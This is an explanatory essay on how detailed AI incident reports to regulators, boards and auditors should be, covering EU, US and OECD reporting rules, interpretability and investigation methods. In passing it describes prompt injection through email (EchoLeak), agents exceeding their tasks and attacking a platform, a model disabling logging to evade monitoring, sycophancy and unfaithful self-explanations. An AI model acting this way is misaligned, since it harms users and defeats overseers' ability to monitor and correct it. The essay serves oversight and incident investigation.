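# Explaining AI system failures to regulators, boards and auditors: how much detail an incident report should give

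## What an incident explanation is, and the four levels it can take

An incident explanation is an account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaved in a way that caused harm, or could have. Its writers usually work for the company that built or ran the system. Its readers usually have to decide something, such as whether the system may go back into service, and most could not check the technical evidence themselves. The writers therefore have to choose how much of that evidence to pass on, and in what form.

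Companies often have to explain AI incidents. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,221 executives at large employers in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year, and 40% of those organisations reported changing their AI governance policy in response. IBM, which sells AI products, commissioned the survey, and nobody audited the answers, so the figures are better evidence that boards are hearing about incidents than of how often systems fail. Companies still largely control what boards and regulators hear. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report, and that governments want this to change.

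### Incidents, reports and oversight bodies

An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or could have caused it. This is close to the working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which includes near misses. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement across the field, with the public AI Incident Database including near misses and legislators tending to define narrower categories of serious harm. The wider definition is more useful for explaining failures. If an employee catches a chatbot's false promise before the customer acts on it, nobody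 loses money, but the promise had the same cause as those that nobody caught.

In an incident report, an organisation informs an oversight body about an incident. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that every mandatory report cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The explanation is probably the least settled part of a report. Sidhu and colleagues compared the reporting frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, and found that all of them cover cause but differ greatly in how much information about it a report should give at the start. They also found no consensus on the purpose of the reports, which could be to provide enough information for someone to work out the cause or simply to flag an event that deserves investigation.

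An oversight body is a regulator, board, auditor or legislative committee that must act on an incident without having built the system. Its members normally lack technical training, and no one expects them to acquire it. According to Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026), directors do not need to become AI experts, but they do need to subject AI to the same oversight and challenge as any other strategic risk. This duty makes an explanation hard to write, because it must be simple enough for directors to follow and still include the doubtful points they may need to challenge.

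### Chronology, apology and blame

A company can hand over a great deal of material about an incident without explaining it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sets out the full chronology, with dates, screenshots and emails. It also records a near-apology from an airline representative, who admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words" and said that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal blamed Air Canada for not taking reasonable care and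 ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

The decision does not explain why the chatbot produced the wrong rule. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal did not need any to decide one customer's refund. As Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) points out, the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care and left the technical workings aside. A regulator could not have learned from this file how many other travellers had received the same answer, or whether the promised update would prevent another wrong answer.

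Aviation authorities keep explanation and blame apart by rule. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the international standard for air accident investigation, the sole objective of a safety investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. Wei and Heim give a practical reason for this separation, based on their review of nine safety-critical industries. People who expect a fine have less reason to volunteer what they know, and reporting systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare. A written explanation can never keep the two entirely apart, because once a writer traces a failure to a decision about training data, somebody will ask who made it. But the explanation only needs to show how the decision affected the system's behaviour.

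### Why there is often no faulty line of code

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions. When it fails, an investigator can often find the instruction responsible, correct it and run the program again. The developers of a language model, the kind of system behind most current chatbots, instead set up a training procedure that adjusts billions of internal connection strengths, or weights, until the model does well at its task. OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that developers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its own model, Claude, does most of what it does.

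A failure can therefore have a cause that cannot be pinned to one place. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors increasingly often. The habit built up over several model generations and, unlike a normal bug, did not trace back to one specific change. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI attributes it to small incentives in training. A more serious case was the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect that the problem arose from a combination of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

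But investigators can trace some AI failures to a specific fault. In May 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every conversation. The code that feeds information to a model and connects it to other tools can also contain bugs. A company should check both the system prompt and this code before saying that it can't explain a failure because its model is inscrutable.

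Interpretability is research into why a model produced a given output. One method is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This takes little effort and is often informative, but OpenAI considers relying on it fully to be brittle. An Anthropic experiment shows one reason for caution. Claude correctly added 36 and 59, and when researchers asked how, it described the school method of carrying the one. When the researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Claude's description was plausible but not faithful, meaning that it did not match the process that produced the answer.

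Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's computation. Anthropic's researchers look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and for circuits, which link features together between the input and the output. They test their findings by changing the features. For example, Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had identified Texas as an intermediate step, and questioning the model could not have provided it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that training might produce tendencies, such as deception, that ordinary deterministic software would never develop, and that developers need to see inside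 models much more clearly to find them.

The methods are still limited. In March 2025, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it showed may have been an artefact of the tools. A person needed several hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words. More than a year later, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still describes existing approaches as giving partial explanations of relatively simple processes. For now, an oversight body that insists on a complete mechanistic explanation of a real incident will probably get only a partial one.

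### Four accounts of one failure

Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot promises customers refunds on sale items, which the shop does not refund. The shop could explain this at four levels. The quoted sentences are invented.

- An event account sets out what happened, in order, with times and consequences. "Between 3 and 19 March the chatbot promised refunds on sale items to 212 customers; staff turned the claims down, complaints followed, and on 20 March we switched the chatbot off."
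- A pattern-level account is a general statement of the conditions under which the system fails and how it then behaves. "When a customer names a well-known brand and asks about a refund that our policy text does not cover, the chatbot promises one; when the brand is obscure, it replies that it does not know and passes the question to staff."
- A design-level account identifies what in the data, training, configuration or safeguards produced the pattern. "We trained the chatbot on conversations in which staff always gave a firm answer about the big brands, we left the rule on sale items out of its policy text, and nothing checked its promises before customers saw them."
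- A mechanistic account describes which computation inside the model produced the behaviour. "The brand name activates a feature for familiar things, this feature suppresses the model's default response of declining to answer, and the model then fills the gap with a likely-sounding refund rule."

The mechanistic sentence is modelled on a mechanism Anthropic found in Claude. A circuit that is on by default makes the model reply that it lacks information, and a feature for known entities switches that circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the facts, the feature can wrongly switch the circuit off, and the model invents an answer. The researchers produced this failure deliberately by activating the "known answer" features, which made Claude claim quite consistently that Michael Batkin, a person unknown to it, plays chess. The sentence only illustrates the form of a mechanistic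 explanation, and refund chatbots may not fail in this way.

The event account lets the shop work out whom to compensate, but not predict which customers the chatbot would mislead next. The pattern-level account makes that prediction possible, and the design-level account identifies things the shop can change. Often these three accounts may be enough. In this example, though, the mechanistic account would suggest that the chatbot may also be inventing delivery dates and warranty terms for the same brands, which the pattern-level sentence leaves out, since nothing in the mechanism is specific to refunds.

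The levels also depend on one another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that opposing behavioural and mechanistic approaches is misleading at best, because studying behaviour reveals the phenomena that need a mechanistic explanation and catalogues their characteristics. For example, nobody at the shop would look for a familiarity feature before noticing that brand names make a difference.

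Researchers have also divided explanations in other ways. *Understanding Large Language Models* sorts interpretability research by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, which are roughly the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries it out. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) distinguishes algorithmic, psychological and behavioural levels. Neither scheme has a separate level for what the developers did. This is a serious gap for regulators, because they issue orders to companies about their data, training and safeguards.

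The framework of Ezell and colleagues comes from accident investigation and is closer to these needs. It sorts the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, but a writer can describe a single cause at more than one level. In their example, a customer-support agent gives generic advice whenever a usage limit stops it from looking up the customer's orders. That description is at the pattern level. At the design level, the writer might report that nobody had given the agent a way to wait and try again.

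### Level and length

The level of an account doesn't depend on its length. A pattern-level account of the refund failure could run to twenty pages if the shop listed every product category, phrasing and language it had tested, with the failure rate for each. A mechanistic account can fit in one sentence. OpenAI trained small models on computer code and studied how one of them closes quoted text with the matching single or double quotation mark. The model records the type of the opening mark, retrieves that information at the end of the text, and produces the same type of mark. The researchers confirmed that the small circuit carrying out these steps still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and that the model failed at the task when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

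They could be so brief because they had done a lot of work to make the model legible, forcing most of its weights to zero, and because it was far smaller than models in commercial use. So when a board asks for less detail, the writer should find out whether it wants fewer pages or a different level of explanation. At any level, a writer can shorten an explanation by omitting true details (abstraction) or by replacing them with a convenient falsehood (idealization).

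### Better understanding or an easier read

It is unclear whether a less detailed account helps a non-specialist understand a failure better or is only easier to read. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex AI in technical detail, and it criticises firms that give consumers technical explanations they cannot understand. But consumers mainly need to know a system's limits and what they can do if it goes wrong, while an oversight body has to judge whether a repair will work.

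*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that people often don't need to know how a system works internally in order to trust it, and would do better to interact with it and verify its outputs. It also cites studies in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. A reader's satisfaction with an incident explanation, at any level, is therefore poor evidence that the explanation informed them.

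A stricter test is what readers can do with the explanation afterwards. Directors who have understood the pattern-level sentence about the furniture shop should be able to predict what the chatbot will reply about an obscure brand. It is much less certain that they would also see that the chatbot might still invent delivery dates after the missing refund rule is added. If the writer left out the mechanism, the report would give them no reason to suspect this.

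## Finding out what the reader must decide and what the rules require

After an incident, a board may have to approve money for a repair, and a regulator may have to choose between a warning and a recall. Each decision raises a different question about why the system failed, and a good answer to one may be useless for another. The writer should find out what the reader has to decide before checking what the law requires. The law sets deadlines and some minimum content but mostly leaves the level of explanation to the writer.

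### Decisions and the questions behind them

Regulators often want to know how large a failure was and what the company has done to fix it. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The companies could answer all of these questions with event accounts and design-level accounts. But the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, and it may need some mechanistic evidence to assess those. For example, if a company monitors a model by reading its chain of thought, a regulator has reason to ask how closely that text matches the model's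 computation.

A regulator may also have to decide on a fine. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) gives the maximum for providers of general-purpose AI models as 3% of annual worldwide turnover. To decide, the regulator needs to know why the company failed to prevent or catch the behaviour, which depends on what the company knew and which checks it ran.

Boards and auditors have different jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities within a company that develops AI models: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Oversight is roughly the board's job and assurance the auditor's. Management bodies also check whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power, so a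 board will often read an explanation to decide what to fund. An auditor has to judge whether a control works. The manager who owns the risk will often have supplied the explanation, so the auditor needs enough detail to test it against other evidence.

| Reader | Decision | "Why" question |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Recall or restrict the system | Why did it fail in these cases and not in others, and where else do the same conditions hold? |
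| Regulator | Fine the company | Why did the company not prevent the failure or catch it sooner? |
| Regulator | Make the company notify those harmed | Why did the failure affect these people, and who else was exposed to it? |
| Board | Fund a fix | Why would this repair stop the failure when a cheaper one would not? |
| Board | Put the system back into service | Why would the system behave differently now from how it behaved on the day of the incident? |
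| Auditor | Accept a control as effective | Why did the control miss this failure, and why would the new version have caught it? |
| Auditor | Accept the company's account of the cause | Why this cause and not another that fits the same evidence? |

The furniture shop's statement about its training conversations would help directors decide whether to pay for retraining, but it would not help a consumer regulator work out which customers the shop should contact. The regulator needs to know the conditions under which the chatbot made false promises, and needs a search of the logs for conversations that met them.

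A company should often give notice of a failure before it has finished explaining it. People who have been harmed need to know what happened to them and whether it is still happening, and the company can usually tell them this without knowing the root cause. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a firm that sells security services, writes that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but the delay shows how long outsiders can wait.

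### What the reporting rules require

The main legal duties come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. There are also the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, an OECD reporting framework, and practices that three US agencies published in October 2026. The table gives the deadline for a first report and what each set of rules requires about the incident's cause.

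| Rules | First report due | Required on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In the Commission's draft template, the likely cause at first and root causes in the final report |
| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | A root-cause analysis |
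| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A short, plain description of the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A short, plain description of the incident |
| OECD common reporting framework | None | Whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories of failure |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | None of their own | The unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them |

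Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in recruitment or to run critical infrastructure. A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a "causal link" between its system and what happened, or finds that such a link is reasonably likely. The final deadlines in the table apply even if the provider has established neither. The threshold is lower for deaths, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

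This wording concerns the link between the system and the harm. If a provider establishes that its recruitment software rejected qualified applicants, it must report this without waiting to find out why. The Commission's draft guidance also counts indirect causes. In an example that a law firm summarises on Mondaq, an AI system gives a wrong medical analysis, a physician relies on it, and the patient is harmed.

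The Commission was due to issue its guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025 but published a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025. A final version may not exist yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists the AI Act guidelines that the Commission issued between May and July 2026 and does not include this guidance.

It is also unclear whether the duty in Article 73 has started in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. But the exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text, do not mention the chapter that contains Article 73. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that duties the amendments do not address keep their existing dates. On a plain reading, Article 73 has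 therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a provider could argue that it does not yet have any high-risk system to report on, though a cautious one would prepare to report anyway.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" without undue delay. The Code of Practice fills in the details. Its root-cause clause covers the model outputs that directly or indirectly led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failed or circumvented safeguards. A company could meet this with pattern-level and design-level accounts. The clause does not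 expressly require a mechanistic account, although a company with good evidence of the mechanism could include it among the contributing factors.

Companies and officials still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, to leave results and hints for one another. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, although Hennis doubts that the event met the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. By contrast, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", which the EU's AI Office already knew about. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*,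 argues that the Act covered the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents.

The Code's signatories agree that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies less reason to be vague, but it doesn't remove the risk of a fine. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that, after the Commission received the DseWiki report, a spokesperson insisted that such reports must be precise about the measures a company proposes. To be precise about a repair, a company needs a clear idea of the cause.

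### Rules in the United States and the OECD framework

California's SB 53 requires less explanation. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not separately require an explanation of the cause.

But a developer may need a causal explanation to know whether it has to report at all. One kind of critical safety incident is a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Suppose a model switches off a logging tool. The developer must determine whether the model was evading oversight or had misread an instruction to free up memory, because only evasion would fit the definition. Sidhu and colleagues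 note that an event can be reportable under this part of the definition before any harm occurs. They also found that the final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition, replacing an earlier one tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

A company also has to investigate the cause of an incident before it can classify it under the practices that the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026. The practices cover "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits or oversight. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker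 directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the event falls outside the definition.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend that companies first meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems the agents compromised. Companies should also notify outsiders whose systems the agents exploited, even if they weren't the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. Companies that follow this guidance would explain more than SB 53 requires, but none has to follow it.

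The OECD framework is the most detailed of these on causes. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the person reporting says whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, chooses from categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and can add detail about failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Fixed categories make reports easier to compare, but they can lead a company to choose a cause before it has investigated. The open questions in the Commission's template avoid this, though Sidhu and colleagues warn that such questions may get uninformative answers without enough guidance.

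### How much detail counts as an explanation

None of these rules settles how detailed an explanation should be. The EU's Court of Justice came closest in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit insufficient. Under EU data protection law, she had a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

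The court held that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the automated decision would be enough. Most people can't work out from a formula why they were refused, and they would have to search a full description for the reason, which might not be there. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. She could then check whether the data that mattered was correct and challenge the decision if it was not.

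The ruling concerns the rights of individuals and does not set a standard for reports to regulators. A regulator has investigative powers and can hire experts, so it may have good reason to ask for the formula that would be useless to a customer. The court relied on this difference when it dealt with trade secrets. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal them, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. But the ruling's reasoning applies quite well to boards, whose members are also non-specialists with a decision to make. They, too, would learn more from being told which change would have prevented the failure than from a printout of the system's settings.

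*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, takes a broader view and describes six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation identifies who developed and managed the system and whom to contact. The other four cover data, fairness, safety and performance, and the system's impact on people and society. These explanations are also mainly for people affected by decisions, but the list is a useful check on incident reports. Engineers may concentrate on the rationale and forget to state who approved the system or how it performed in tests, and a board could easily need those facts more than the rationale.

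Financial supervisors have a different problem because nobody may be able to explain a bank's model fully. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a Financial Stability Institute paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues point out that common explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. They suggest that supervisors might accept less explainability where a complex model performs better, provided that the bank has adequate safeguards, such as good data governance, monitoring and human oversight. A supervisor who takes this approach needs the explanation to show whether the safeguards would hold even if the stated cause were wrong. That makes the design-level account particularly important, and the writer should say which parts of the behaviour remain unexplained.

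### From first notice to final report

A company rarely knows the root cause when its first deadline arrives, so Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, followed by a complete one. The European Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), follows the same approach. In the initial report, a provider describes what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality", and states what it still plans to investigate and when it will send the next report. Follow-up reports contain preliminary results. Only the final report has a field for possible root causes and a conclusion. In that report, the provider must also state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate.

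The level of explanation can change with each report. Suppose a recruitment system has been rejecting women unfairly. These reports are invented.

- Initial report, an event account with a suspected cause: "Between 4 May and 10 June the system rejected 340 qualified applicants, 290 of them women. We suspect the software update of 3 May, but have not confirmed this."
- Follow-up report, a pattern-level account: "The system rejects applicants whose CV shows a gap in employment of more than six months, whatever their qualifications. The version from before the update does the same, so we no longer suspect the update."
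- Final report, a design-level account: "We trained the system on past decisions by recruiters who had turned down applicants with career gaps. Our fairness test used only CVs without gaps, so it could not reveal the problem."

In this example the later reports also correct the first one. If the company had said in its first report that the update caused the failure, it might have reversed the update, closed the case and kept rejecting the same people. It would also have missed everyone the system rejected before May. A writer should therefore label a suspected cause as suspected, and say in the next report whether the evidence supported it.

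The change of level does not justify an empty first report. Under Article 73, the authority must take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, within seven days of receiving the notification. It may have to decide long before the company has finished investigating. If the company already knows the conditions under which the system fails, it should include them in the first notice so that the authority can restrict the system only in those conditions.

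The final report also depends on evidence that a hasty repair could destroy. Article 73 requires a provider to inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Preserving the original system matters more for AI than for most products, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop saw this variability as an obstacle to reproducing incidents. If the provider has also changed the model, it may never find out why the original failed.

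Under the Code of Practice, a developer updates its report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Because the 60 days start only at resolution, a long investigation need not force a company to guess at the cause. SB 53 has no comparable sequence of reports, so a California official who wants to know the cause may have to ask for it separately.

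### More than one system and more than one cause

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes that one system causes one incident on one occasion. In their example, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and drove up prices without instructions to coordinate. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner intended. If so, a report from any one owner would show no malfunction, and no owner alone could identify the cause.

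They also describe harm that builds up over many small events. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack in which the attackers split their work into tasks for Claude that each looked innocent. They think no single task would clearly be reportable under the draft guidance, although together the tasks formed a serious attack.

The objection seems right about the template, which has room for only one system name, one model, one software version and one range of dates. It would be hard to use for the events on DseWiki, where investigators attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents over more than seven weeks. The objection is weaker against the template's wording on causes, because the field for root causes is in the plural and allows free text, so a provider that knew about an interaction could describe it there. The fuel example has a further problem, because pricing algorithms may not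 count as high-risk systems and higher prices may not count as serious harm. Better wording on causes would not bring such cases within Article 73.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise explicitly that interactions between systems can cause failures, and to include cumulative harm from several occurrences. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report confidentially, since an outsider may see a pattern that no single provider can. The OECD framework already does some of this by distinguishing contributing factors from direct causes and covering whether several interacting systems were involved.

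An opinion article, Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, proposes a short common record for incidents in which an agent exceeds its task. The record would state the original assignment and the agent's tools, the action that went beyond the assignment, how someone detected and contained it, the effects on others, and the conditions for resuming work. It would also separate observed behaviour from hypotheses about what the agent intended. If every company involved in an incident used this format, an investigator could combine their records and look for an interaction that none of them had noticed. Companies would still have to agree to share their records, and the article proposes confidential technical reports alongside public summaries to make that easier.

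Until the forms change, a writer can still avoid making an incident look simpler than it was. If another company's agent or a customer's software contributed to the failure, the report should say so, even if the form has room for only one system. It should also say which logs the company could not obtain. Otherwise a regulator may order one provider to change its model when preventing the failure would have required changing how two systems exchange information.

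## Establishing the cause before explaining it

The recruitment company in the example above avoided reporting the wrong cause only because it tested the older version of its software. Several explanations will often fit the same records, so a company that stops at the first plausible one to meet a deadline may get the cause wrong. Investigators can work in four steps: preserve the records, reproduce the behaviour, list the explanations that fit it, and run an intervention to distinguish between them. An intervention changes one factor and holds the others fixed, to see whether the behaviour changes.

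### Preserving the records

Some evidence about an AI failure disappears almost at once. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence by how quickly it is lost and recommends collecting the most fragile first. The model's internal activity tops the list because the hardware may overwrite it during a single request. The full text the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents, comes next. It usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. The store of documents from which a chatbot draws its facts lasts longer, but it changes whenever staff edit it. Weights and training data are the most durable, but usually only the developer has them. The company that first notices the harm therefore often can't reach the evidence that would best explain it.

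Investigators cannot recover information that a company never recorded. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep complete logs for a default period, and for longer where an agent can do more damage, for example by making purchases. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a customer complained after six weeks, the conversation might have been deleted. Investigators also need to check that surviving logs are genuine. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts examined after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were spoofed.

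When a company uses another firm's model, the provider may update it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. Without this record, an investigator may be testing a different system from the one that failed. The report should at least give the model's version number and state whether the provider has confirmed the version.

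### Reproducing the behaviour

Because a language model's responses vary, investigators reproduce a failure by running the system many times and measuring how often it fails. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 13% of runs. An investigator who repeats the task ten times has about a one in four chance of never seeing the shortcut. With thirty runs, the chance falls below 2%. A regulator therefore learns very little from "We could not reproduce the failure" unless the report also gives the number of runs.

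*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who study such incidents, says that investigators need at least the message history and copies of the file system for an agent that works with files and tools. Even these may not be enough if the agent used live websites or other outside services. The post suggests that another language model could simulate those services' replies. This seems a reasonable substitute, but the incident report should mention it, since the agent might behave differently with simulated replies.

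### Listing the possible causes

The framework of Ezell and colleagues groups the possible causes of an incident into three types, which helps investigators avoid settling on the first explanation they think of. System factors are development and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors are conditions of a particular use, such as the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

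They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything.

| Factor | In EchoLeak | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the model did not filter out the malicious email or stop the leak | System prompt, documentation, change logs, logs of each software component |
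| Contextual | An attacker could place instructions in an inbox that Copilot had access to | User prompts, retrieved content, and the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive | Copilot did not recognise the instructions as malicious, or recognised them and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

The two possibilities in the last row would need different fixes. If Copilot did not recognise the attack, Microsoft might mark more clearly which text came from the user. If it recognised the attack and complied anyway, clearer marking might achieve little. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information which had happened, and they list the model's reasoning among the records an investigator would need.

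Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that an observer can identify in the agent's behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website might fail to understand that a subscription requires repeated billing. Such errors arise from system and contextual factors, so a report that ends with "the agent misunderstood" mostly restates the failure. The writer still has to find out what led to the misunderstanding.

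Dehghantanha and Homayoun list more specific possible causes, including poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, malicious instructions in the input and a model that someone has secretly replaced. They also include the possibility that nobody attacked the system and it produced a harmful output while working as built. A security team that begins by looking for an intruder could easily overlook this possibility.

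### How access limits the causal claim

What an investigator can claim depends partly on what they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. The developer usually has this.
- Grey-box access covers logs, prompts, stored documents and records of tool use, but not the weights or training data. This is the usual position of a company that deploys another firm's model.
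- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator often starts here.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun invent an example in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer reports with high confidence that the behaviour is linked to poisoned examples in the training data. The firm reports with medium confidence that a suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator can show that the assistant gives harmful advice systematically, but cannot tell whether the cause lies in the model or its inputs, so it has low confidence in any cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would have the firm grade each claim separately in its incident report, which seems right, since one report will often combine evidence from all three parties.

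But greater access doesn't guarantee a better-supported claim. The developer in the example relies on training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples influenced a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that such methods give indications rather than proof. The developer also has an interest in the answer, and the regulator can't check it. By contrast, anyone who can edit a system prompt and rerun the same model can test whether the prompt matters, even without seeing the weights. So access mainly determines which causes an investigator can test. A firm with grey-box access can experiment with prompts, documents and tools, but can only infer what happened in training.

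### Deliberate misbehaviour or a mistake

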